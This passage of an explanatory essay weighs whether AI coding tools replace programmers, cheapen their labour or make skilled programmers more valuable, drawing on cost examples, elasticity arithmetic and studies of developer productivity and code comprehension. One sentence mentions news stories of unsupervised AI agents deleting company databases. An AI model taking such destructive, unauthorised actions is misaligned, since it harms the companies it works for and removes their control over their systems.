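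But employers can change which tasks make up a job. Autor and Thompson assume that tasks come in fixed bundles because splitting them up would require too much communication, whereas Babbage argued that splitting them up can save money. A company could have several cheaper workers direct the agents and keep one expert to review the output. Whether this saves money depends largely on how much there is to review.

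### What the cheaper worker has to achieve

Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled programmer costs $180,000 a year and produces one unit of software in that time. A less skilled worker with an AI tool costs $60,000 a year and produces half a unit, so a full unit costs $120,000 before an expert reviews it. If the expert also costs $180,000 a year, the employer can pay for substantial review and still save money, as long as it takes less than four months per unit.

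The comparison is lopsided, though, because only the cheaper worker has an AI tool. If the company also gives the expert a tool that costs $10,000 and raises output by 50%, the expert's cost per unit falls to $190,000 ÷ 1.5, or about $127,000. The cheaper route then saves less than $7,000 before the cost of any review. If review takes 4% of an expert's year, or about two weeks, the saving is gone.

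The result changes a great deal if the tool helps the cheaper worker more:

| Cheaper worker's yearly output | Cost per unit before review | Review that removes the saving, expert without AI | Review that removes the saving, expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit | $120,000 | 33% of an expert's year | 4% |
| Three-quarters of a unit | $80,000 | 56% | 26% |
| One unit | $60,000 | 67% | 37% |

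Replacing a skilled programmer with a cheaper one therefore saves money only if the tool closes much of the gap in output between them. Colleagues also review an expert's code, so only the extra review that the cheaper worker's code needs counts against the savings.

Cheaper competitors could also lower experts' pay without replacing any of them. To match a cost of $120,000 per unit, an expert would have to accept a salary of $120,000 without the AI tool, a cut of a third, or $170,000 with it. So a skilled programmer's best defence against a cheaper rival with AI may be to use AI too.

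Employers can easily underestimate the cost of review, because a lower salary shows up in the budget at once, while the extra hours senior staff spend reviewing code do not. Wolfgang Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a related mistake he calls "capability masking", in which managers see plausible output from an AI tool and believe they have replaced a skill they still depend on. They hire less, and the problems appear later as slow reviews, lost knowledge of how the systems work and too few people in training. Rohde builds his theory from other people's findings and doesn't measure how large these problems are. If he is right, some companies will choose cheaper workers with AI tools even where this loses money, at least for a few years.

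Other employers may make the same calculation and instead give the beginner's work to an expert with AI. Pieter Levels, an independent developer, says this has already eliminated the low and middle tiers of the job market, because existing engineers can tell an AI tool to do that work. In his account, cheaper workers lose jobs to more expensive ones, which is the reverse of what MacWright feared. Ayende quotes Levels in *The role of junior developers in the world of LLMs* and disagrees, having hired a junior developer, a mid-level developer and an intern in the previous month. Both accounts are anecdotes, so they are weak evidence about employers in general.

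### Programming as a skill in every job

People in other jobs may write software themselves, so companies may not need to hire cheaper programmers to do it. Laurie Voss (2026), in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, argues that programming is turning from a job title into a skill that people in many jobs have, as typing did when companies stopped employing typists. Early in 2025 Voss predicted that AI would create many more programmers. Voss now thinks it has, but that they are marketers, teachers and product managers who don't call themselves programmers. A marketing manager who builds a dashboard with an AI tool still counts as a marketing manager in government statistics.

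Voss supports this with usage figures. Lovable, which sells a tool for building applications from plain-English descriptions, says 60% of its users are not developers. Vercel, another software company, says the same of 63% of people who program this way. New submissions to Apple's App Store rose by 24% in 2025 after eight years of decline. The first two figures come from companies that profit from the trend, and none of the three shows whether anyone would otherwise have paid a programmer. Many of these projects probably replace a spreadsheet or don't replace anything.

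The comparison with typists differs from the accounts of Dash and MacWright because the people taking over the work are not cheaper. Managers who began to type their own letters earned more than the typists they displaced, but typing a letter had become easier than dictating one and correcting the draft. A lawyer who writes a script to check contracts may likewise be paid more per hour than a programmer. The firm saves the time the lawyer would have spent explaining contracts to a programmer, who might still have misunderstood. This kind of non-expert code generation could spread even if untrained people never became efficient programmers. It is limited to software that one person can specify, use and check alone. A payment system that thousands of customers rely on is well beyond that limit, and Voss worries that millions of new builders are releasing programs nobody has reviewed.

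### Two forecasts that failed

People have predicted before that untrained or cheaper workers would take over programming. James Martin, a widely read British consultant, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) that companies were acquiring computers much faster than anyone could train programmers, so office staff would have to produce many of their own applications. They would use query languages, report generators and other tools that needed little conventional code.

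Martin was partly right, because spreadsheets and databases let accountants and clerks build things that once required a programmer. But employers kept hiring programmers, and in the 1990s the industry complained of a worldwide shortage. The new tools handled the kinds of reports and forms their designers had foreseen, but anything unusual still required someone who could write code.

In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), Edward Yourdon, an American authority on software methods, predicted that programmers abroad would put large numbers of Americans out of work by the end of the decade unless American companies improved their methods. The programmers abroad were cheaper and, in his opinion, often more disciplined. The internet boom followed instead, and in 1996 Yourdon reversed his forecast in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer*. The fear returned within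 a few years. The historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *Letting the computer boys take over*, treats later worries about losing programming jobs to India and Pakistan as part of a much longer argument between programmers, who saw their work as a craft, and managers who wanted to run it scientifically.

Martin's failed prediction is the weaker precedent. His tools could do only what someone had specified in advance, such as produce a fixed set of reports and forms, whereas an AI agent can write general-purpose code from an English description. Autor and Thompson stress that current AI learns from examples and picks up skills that nobody can put into explicit rules. Yourdon's failed prediction is harder to dismiss because the workers he had in mind were trained programmers who were good enough without AI and earned far less than Americans. American employers could have replaced their programmers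 on a large scale in the 1990s, but they hired more Americans because demand for software grew so fast. A different result now would require demand to grow more slowly relative to the supply of cheap labour than it did then, which is possible given how fast AI tools are spreading.

### Effects on jobs, pay, seniority and location

If this account is right, the number of people who produce software should hold steady or rise while total wages fall. In the cost example, matching the output of ten experts takes twenty cheaper workers plus some reviewers. Some of the growth might not appear in official counts of programmers, because the new workers could have job titles like analyst or product manager.

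If cheaper workers with AI tools are replacing skilled programmers, pay should fall even where the number of jobs doesn't, and the extra money employers pay for experience should shrink. Average pay is a poor guide, because it drops whenever a company hires more beginners, even if nobody earns less than before. It is better to compare people with the same experience in the same role over time. Falling pay with steady or rising employment, as happened to the inventory clerks, would be the most distinctive evidence that AI is deskilling programming.

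If this account is right, beginners should gain ground on experienced programmers, apart from the few whom companies keep as reviewers. Voss reports that IBM is tripling entry-level hiring on the theory that juniors with AI can do work that used to need seniors. But the payroll data in the same article show the youngest US developers losing jobs while older ones gain them. Defenders of the account can answer that the cheaper worker is more likely to be a contractor or someone from the product team than a junior programmer. That is a fair reply, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any new hire could then count as the cheaper worker.

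The largest savings should come from offshoring. If a contractor abroad costs $30,000, uses the same $10,000 tool and produces half a unit, a unit costs $80,000. This remains cheaper than hiring an expert with AI as long as review takes less than 26% of an expert's year. Programming jobs should therefore grow in low-wage countries.

Those gains might not last. In Autor and Thompson's model, employment in a newly deskilled occupation rises at first and then slowly contracts as automation advances. They also note that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than either could alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. A tool that makes an untrained worker nearly as good as an expert is already doing most of the work, and if it keeps improving, the employer may soon have no reason to pay the untrained worker either.

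## The case that AI makes skilled programmers more valuable

If AI makes code easier to produce, the people who decide what to build and check that it works may become more valuable, because they will have more to decide and check. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare software work to a sandwich in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The top layer is deciding (framing the problem, specifying what the program should do and planning the work), the middle is executing (designing and writing the code), and the bottom is delivering (testing the result, fitting it into existing systems and maintaining it). A developer may move between the layers many times in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has already shrunk the middle layer and left the other two about the same size.

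Deciding what to build takes a long time because the team has to find out what users need, what the organisation's priorities are and sometimes what regulators require. Rushing this causes problems later. Delivering software also takes a long time because the team has to answer for what it releases. Both depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business, which engineers need time to build even if an agent typed every line. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to chief executives' figures for the share of code that AI writes.

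Proponents find an early form of the argument in *No Silver Bullet*, a forty-year-old essay by Fred Brooks. Brooks distinguished the accidental complexity of software, which comes from clumsy languages and tools, from its essential complexity, which is the difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. Better tools reduce only the accidental part, so he doubted that any one technology, including AI, would make programmers ten times as productive.

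How much this matters depends on how much of their time programmers spent coding to begin with. A 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises on his technology blog, found that they spent about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code, 14% debugging and 8% running tests. Meetings took another 15% and email 10%. If a tool made writing and reading code instant and changed nothing else, the same work would take 85% of the time, so output would rise by 18% (1 ÷ 0.85). If it eliminated debugging and testing as well, output would rise by 59%. But estimates of coding time in the earlier research that the study reviewed ranged from 9% to 61%. At 61%, instant coding would raise output by 156%.

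### Weak links

Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and has time to review ten. An AI tool then lets it write thirty, but the team still releases ten because nobody has time to review the rest. Another programmer who only writes code would now add nothing, while each extra review would allow another release. Economists call this the *weak-link* idea. When steps depend on each other, the slowest one limits the whole, and speeding up one step raises the value of the others.

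Real teams have more options than this. They can skim the safest changes, or have an agent write three versions and review only the best. A large study has now examined how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human attention.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, and compared three generations of tools. *Autocomplete* is the original Copilot of 2022. *Interactive agents*, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, work while the developer watches. *Autonomous agents*, such as the online version of Codex, work on a task on their own and return a finished proposal.

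To identify who used which AI tools, the economists combined Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use with traces that agents leave in public projects, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer who had submitted work on the same date one year earlier, because developers in the same period might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They measured output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption because people experiment a lot at first, and activity more than tripled in the first week with an interactive agent.

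The study follows code through the stages between typing and publication. Developers save related changes together as a *commit*. They open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review and accept a set of commits. A *release* is a numbered version of the program, packaged for people to use.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
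| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no figure | +30% |

The gains shrink at nearly every stage, from 180% in commits to 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The last column adds separate estimates for different developers, so no single group went from no AI to all three tools and showed these gains. It also leaves out any effect of autonomous agents on releases, because agents can't publish a release themselves and the economists could not isolate their contribution to the releases that people made. But even without those agents, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%.

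Developers may adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that have no AI in them. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Docker may itself make people more productive, so they treat 23% as the most that busy periods could explain. Busy periods therefore can't account for most of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

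The effects behind these averages vary widely. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like companies' full-time professionals. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of the Copilot and Codex agents. The effect of Claude Code on commits also jumped after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the effects of newer models.

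A release that fixes one bug counts the same as a release with twenty new features, so 30% is too low if developers now put more into each release. The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out the internal software that many companies pay programmers to write.

App store data are a rough measure of demand for the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings for new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from 79% to 86%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that phone apps compete for limited attention, whereas companies still have many processes that software could automate.

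### The elasticity calculation

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If it is below 1, the two inputs are poor replacements for each other. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25 for AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which makes them strong complements.

A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows what 0.25 means. With equal weights on the AI input *A* and the human input *H*, output is

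*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Set both inputs to 1, so that output is also 1, and then raise the AI input to 2.8, the same increase as in commits. Since 2.8³ is about 22, *A*^ρ falls to 0.046. The average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and raising that to the power −⅓ gives 1.24. Output has risen by 24%. If the AI input becomes infinite, *A*^ρ falls to zero, the average is 0.5 and output is 1.26. No amount of AI can raise output by more than 26% while human input stays the same.

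Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain from 2.8 times the AI input | Most that AI alone can add | What a little extra human work adds, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% | 2.4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 67% | no limit | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 79% | no limit | 1.3 times |

The last column is the reason to expect skilled people to become more valuable. At 0.25, a little extra deciding or reviewing adds 2.4 times as much output as it did before the AI arrived, while a little extra code adds 4% of what it used to. By this calculation, a programmer whose main skill is turning specifications into code becomes less valuable, however good the code is.

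These figures are quantities of software, but pay also depends on its price, which should fall as software becomes more plentiful. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%, selling 24% more software requires a price cut of about 19%, and extra human work is still worth 1.9 times as much as before. If a 1% cut raises sales by only 0.2%, the price has to fall by two-thirds, and extra human work becomes worth 19% less. In this model, human work gains value whenever the price elasticity of demand is greater than the elasticity of substitution, which is only 0.25 here. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the elasticity of demand for software to be well above that, so they think the need for engineers may grow.

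The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the arithmetic. Demirer and colleagues got it by fitting their model to the autocomplete results alone, and they call the model highly stylised. The model keeps human effort at each stage fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. They also estimated that the code arriving from the previous stage has a weight of 0.75, not the 0.5 in the example above. With that weight and the five steps between lines of code and releases, a tool that only writes code could raise releases by at most about 9%.

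Autocomplete, at 10%, is close to that ceiling, and interactive agents, at 20%, already exceed it. Demirer and colleagues think this kind of gap appears because agents also help with later stages, such as by summarising changes for reviewers. So the low ceiling applies to tools that only write code, and the tools programmers use now do more than that.

### Which tasks come apart

The weak-link argument rests on the assumption that one person will keep deciding, coding and checking. But a company could split up the job, as Babbage's pin makers did. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on a job depends on how costly it is to separate the job's tasks. In a *weak bundle*, an employer can cheaply hand one task to a machine, and the job narrows. In a *strong bundle*, separating the tasks costs too much, so the machine helps a person who still does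 the whole job. The three economists develop the idea in a book, *Messy Jobs*.

Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why the tasks in a job can be hard to separate. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance which task will come up. A bug report about a wrong total, for example, might need a one-character fix or reveal that two systems define a customer differently. Sometimes doing one task makes a person better at another. And when a person and a machine produce something together, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a failure, so clients and regulators want one person to be responsible for the whole result.

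Writing code and debugging it are tasks that support each other. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) considers a developer who spends half the day on each and then hands the coding to AI. This would save half the day if debugging took no longer than before, but people often find mistakes faster in code they wrote themselves. If debugging takes six hours instead of four because the code is unfamiliar, the developer saves only a quarter of the day, and if it takes eight, the developer saves no time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that supervising agents is surprisingly time-consuming, and they cite research on open-source developers in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the work people saved.

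Other coding is easy to separate from the rest of a job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* presents a model in which automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces. A pull request is a fairly standard interface. A company can give an agent a written specification and automated tests and get back a proposal in the same form that a colleague would submit. The "computer programmers" in US statistics do this kind of work, so their jobs are easier to split than those of software developers.

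A strong bundle protects the people who keep the job, but not necessarily the number of jobs. Online booking took over the part of travel agents' work that was easy to separate. Garicano notes that employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com boom, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The agents who stayed sell planning and advice to richer customers. Programming could go the same way, with AI making skilled programmers more valuable while putting most of their colleagues out of work.

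Bundles can also weaken over time. Garicano considers unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk. Companies keep tasks together partly because handing work from one person to another is expensive, but Coy points out in *May Your Job Be Messy* that coordinating with an AI collaborator costs almost nothing. If AI then takes the demanding tasks out of a job, pay falls, as it did for the inventory clerks. AI that at first complements skilled programmers could in this way end up letting cheaper, less skilled workers do their jobs.

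### If agents also decide and review

The main objection is that AI will take over deciding and delivering next. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits, because they submit finished proposals themselves. Demirer and colleagues write that the bottleneck is moving towards later stages and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. The programmer Simon Willison, who agrees with much of the sandwich argument, finds that AI already helps him decide and verify. He thinks his value now comes from deeply understanding the problems and the agents' solutions.

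People could also spend less time checking even if agents don't become good reviewers. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that when an agent carries out several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result. Suppose a change takes three steps, each check takes an hour, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. Checking every step and repeating the failures takes 3.3 hours on average (3 ÷ 0.9). Checking only at the end, and redoing all three steps if any failed, takes 1.4 hours, because all three succeed 73% of the time. With a success rate of 50%, checking each step takes six hours and checking at the end takes eight. The methods break even at about 58%, so a modest improvement in a model can lead a company to reorganise its work abruptly. The example favours checking only at the end, since it assumes that a final check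 takes no longer than a check of one step and catches every mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies. The first is that once AI can make a certain kind of decision well, every company can use it, so that decision no longer gives anyone an advantage, and competition pushes people towards harder decisions about more complex software. The second is that society can keep people accountable through law and professional norms, even if the technical obstacles disappear. Liability rules already do much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories about unsupervised agents deleting company databases make the news precisely because few teams work so carelessly.

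Garicano adds that someone in a company has to settle matters that no contract or plan covers, and that people accept such decisions partly because they can blame, sue or dismiss whoever made them. They can't do that to an AI agent. He grants that the law could one day give AI systems this kind of standing, but the institutions that give it to people took centuries to build.

These replies make a good case that some people will remain in charge of software, but they give much less evidence about how many. One engineer can be accountable for the work of fifty agents, just as one manager can be for the work of fifty people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who lifts what once took many labourers. If the deciding and checking left to people take a fifth of the labour that a piece of software used to need, output has to grow fivefold to save every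 job, just as under direct substitution. The argument from competition is more promising, because harder decisions could create new work, but not everyone who made the old decisions will be able to make the harder ones. Demirer's own advice also points to fewer people per project. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer tells companies to make teams smaller first, then either move people to the later stages or run more teams.

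### Predictions of the three accounts

If AI complements skilled programmers, pay should rise for people who design systems, review changes and answer for the results, and fall for people who mainly write code from specifications. The pay premium for experience should therefore grow, whereas the cheaper-labour account predicts that it will shrink. Markus' Academy's summary describes the two possibilities as AI working below an expert, who then directs many agents, or above a less trained worker, who relies on the machine's expertise.

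Beginners are likely to lose ground whether AI complements skilled programmers or replaces programmers directly, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't show which is happening. Senior developers' pay and employment are a better test, because both should keep rising if the tools complement them.

Complementarity is least useful for predicting where programming jobs will be located. Work that requires close knowledge of users and the business should stay near them, and contractors who code from specifications should lose orders. But an experienced engineer responsible for a whole product benefits from the tools in Bangalore just as in Seattle, so there is no reason to expect programming jobs in general to move to low-wage countries.

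| | Direct substitution | Cheaper-labour substitution | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Falls, first where a company needs a fixed amount of software | Holds steady or rises, partly under other job titles | Holds steady or rises if buyers want enough extra software |
| Pay | Total wages fall; salaries fall too if programmers can't easily find other work | Falls for the same role and experience; the premium for experience shrinks | Rises for people who decide and review, falls for those who only write code; the premium for experience grows |
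| Junior and senior staff | Juniors lose jobs first, seniors later | Less experienced workers gain on seniors, apart from a few reviewers | Seniors gain and keep gaining; juniors lose routine coding work |
| Location | Largest losses in high-wage countries; contractors abroad lose work too | Jobs grow in low-wage countries | No general move abroad; contractors who code from specifications lose work |

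## Can people without programming training now do skilled programming work?

People without programming training can now get working code from an AI agent, at least for problems they understand well. It is less clear that they can do the work employers pay skilled programmers for, and the claim that cheaper workers threaten programmers' jobs depends on their being able to.

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The researchers had an AI model read each transcript and infer the user's occupation and whether the program worked, because they could not ask the users themselves.

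### Knowing how to code and knowing the problem

The model inferred each person's occupation from file names, vocabulary and the documents they referred to, such as legal filings or clinical data. The researchers told it not to treat coding itself as evidence of a programming job, so a lawyer who built a script to check contracts counts as a lawyer. The model found enough clues in about 70% of sessions.

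A separate rating, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, describes how well someone knows the task, whatever their job. The model based this rating on how precisely people gave instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a script must apply when it reconciles the accounts, and noticing the unusual month-end case the script gets wrong.

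The model also classified each person's result as a success, a partial success or a failure. For a *verified success*, the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the person confirming that the result worked. The researchers left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

| | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
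| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert at the task, all sessions | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Success rates for people who worked in software and people who didn't differed by five percentage points on the strict measure and one on the loose measure. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Knowing the task mattered more than occupation. Novices reached verified success about half as often as everyone else, even in comparisons of sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem helped nearly as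 much as mastery.

The difference was largest when something went wrong. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, while novices did so in 4%, even though the experts' troubled tasks were worth about twice as much and were probably harder. Experts also handed over more work at a time, and each of their instructions typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's instruction.

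### Why a small gap doesn't make people interchangeable

Anthropic's researchers conclude that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming. That seems right for the programs people choose to build for themselves. It doesn't follow that a marketing manager could take over an engineer's work, because the two brought different tasks to the agent, and a replacement couldn't choose which tasks to do. The manager may have built a dashboard while the engineer changed a payment system. The percentages by occupation are plain shares of sessions, without the adjustments the researchers made for expertise. The small gap could mean that both groups are equally good at the same work, or that each group picks work it can manage.

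Occupation is also a poor guide to training. The US government's classification, which the study uses, classes the heads of computer departments as managers. Scientists are one of the larger groups in the sample, and many of them learned to program at university. Some people outside software occupations can therefore code well, and the study can't separate them from those who can't.

Knowing how to code and knowing the problem are also harder to separate than the accountant example suggests. When the task is to speed up a database or reorganise an old program, the problem is itself a programming problem. The study's own example of an expert conversation shows deep knowledge of a codebase and its technical environment. So the expertise that the study found to matter helps the accountant who needs a script, but it also protects the engineer from being replaced by the accountant.

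Because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, some of the link between them may come from the method. If the agent keeps correcting a confused user, the user gets a lower expertise rating and the session is more likely to fail. User confirmation is also weak evidence of success, since a novice may be satisfied with a faulty program. The researchers suggest that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied. The study did not track whether people later used the code, and it leaves out automated sessions with no back-and-forth between person and agent, which make up a substantial share of use. Anthropic benefits if people outside software believe they can use its product, though it published the instructions it gave the model and lists most of these limits.

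As models improved over the seven months, success rates rose both for people who work in software and for people who don't, but the five-point gap between them didn't change. This evidence suggests that non-experts can generate code well in their own jobs, where they know the problem and choose the task. The case for hiring a cheaper person to do a programmer's job needs evidence that the tools make up for a lack of skill on the same work.

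### Who gains more from the tools

Controlled studies of trained programmers can only partly answer this question because they exclude people with no training, but they can show whether AI tools bring beginners closer to experts.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines three field experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some developers the original GitHub Copilot before the others. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of 6% to 46% (the standard error is 10.3 percentage points). Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* reports gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior developers, and 8% to 13% for senior developers. Juniors were also more likely to use the tool, which may account for some of the difference.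 The economists had no access to the code, so they could not judge its quality.

That result supports the cheaper-labour account because the tool narrowed the gap between junior and senior staff. A much larger study suggests the opposite. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, using functions from 2018, before capable models existed, as examples of human work. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

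The researchers then compared each American developer's output in different quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among experienced developers. They found no significant effect among early-career developers, even though newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%. Experienced developers also branched out more into unfamiliar kinds of software. The estimated increases in commits are probably too low, because mistakes in recognising AI code make its effect look smaller. The data come from public Python projects and predate coding agents.

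Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That could explain why beginners might gain most on a task that somebody else has defined and written tests for, while experts gain more in a large project. Suppose a beginner and an expert both use AI on such a task, and each needs two hours to describe it, run the tests and fix what fails. In a large system, they must also check that the change fits code the tests don't cover. That might take the expert an hour and a half but the beginner ten hours, because he has to learn how the system works.

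| Hours needed | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Set task, by hand | 10 | 4 |
| Set task, with AI | 2 | 2 |
| Change to a large system, by hand | 12 | 5 |
| Change to a large system, with AI | 12 | 3.5 |

On the set task, AI cuts the time a beginner needs by 80% and the time an expert needs by 50%. In the large system, it cuts the expert's time by 30% but saves the beginner no time.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies published up to 2025. In laboratory experiments, AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 77% of people working without it. The gain was 0.19 standard deviations in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither gain was statistically significant.

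But the experiments that favoured juniors took place in real companies, so the setting can't be the whole explanation. A junior developer's work in a company often resembles a set task, because a senior colleague has already described it and will review the result. In the example, suppose the beginner leaves the ten hours of checking to a colleague. The beginner then finishes many more tasks, but the colleague has less time for other work. Counting completed tasks without looking at the code would miss this shift in work.

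The reversal is therefore plausible but not established. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between students and experienced programmers across their studies, although their 16 estimates were too few to rule out a difference.

### Trials that newer tools made harder to run

People who doubt that AI helps experts often cite a 2025 trial, which METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes in an update on the work. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed that AI had sped them up. According to Rohde, they complained that the tools lacked undocumented knowledge of the project, such as the need to keep a new version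 compatible with older ones.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers refused to do half their work without AI at that rate. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

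Developers may have held tasks back from the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended new projects where AI might have saved more time. The 19% slowdown was good reason to be wary of programmers' own impressions in early 2025, but it is poor evidence of what experts gain from the tools now.

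In its latest experiment, METR avoided the problem by giving everyone an AI model. Participants in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This small pilot doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it, but it suggests that findings about older models go out of date quickly.

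Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that people tend to think about speed when they answer, which overstates the value. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the project may hardly need one.

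This evidence doesn't show whether agents help beginners more than experts. Participants in METR's second trial had a median of ten years' experience, so the trial can't show how beginners do. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's GitHub data on agents, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains, but highly skilled developers can also post little public code.

### Whether people understand the code they get

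Someone who can't understand a program has to rely on tests, the agent or a colleague to find its mistakes. Several recent experiments measured how well people understood code that an AI tool wrote for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments and adds its own.

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a package of ready-made code, with or without AI assistance. The AI group scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially those who had left the coding to the AI. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students with the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program and found that Copilot improved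 their performance but not their understanding. People who checked its output often understood more.

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers, all of whom could program in Java. Each participant wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third program. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program, such as a reversed condition or a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without help. They had kept this part of the experiment secret so that participants wouldn't study their code unusually closely.

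Participants found 89% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code from the chatbot and 67% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimate that finding one error took 33 seconds in people's own code, 42 in the chatbot's and 87 in unseen code. So prompting a chatbot and fitting its answer into a program teaches people something about the code, but less than writing it. Participants did worst when they pasted in most of the chatbot's code and copied the task description into their prompts.

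The chatbot seems to save time on programs this small. It cut the average writing time from about 25 minutes to under 15, and the search for errors took only half a minute longer. But participants who used it missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% without it, and they didn't use the time they had saved to test more. Ten admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One described stopping once the tests passed and leaving any problems for later.

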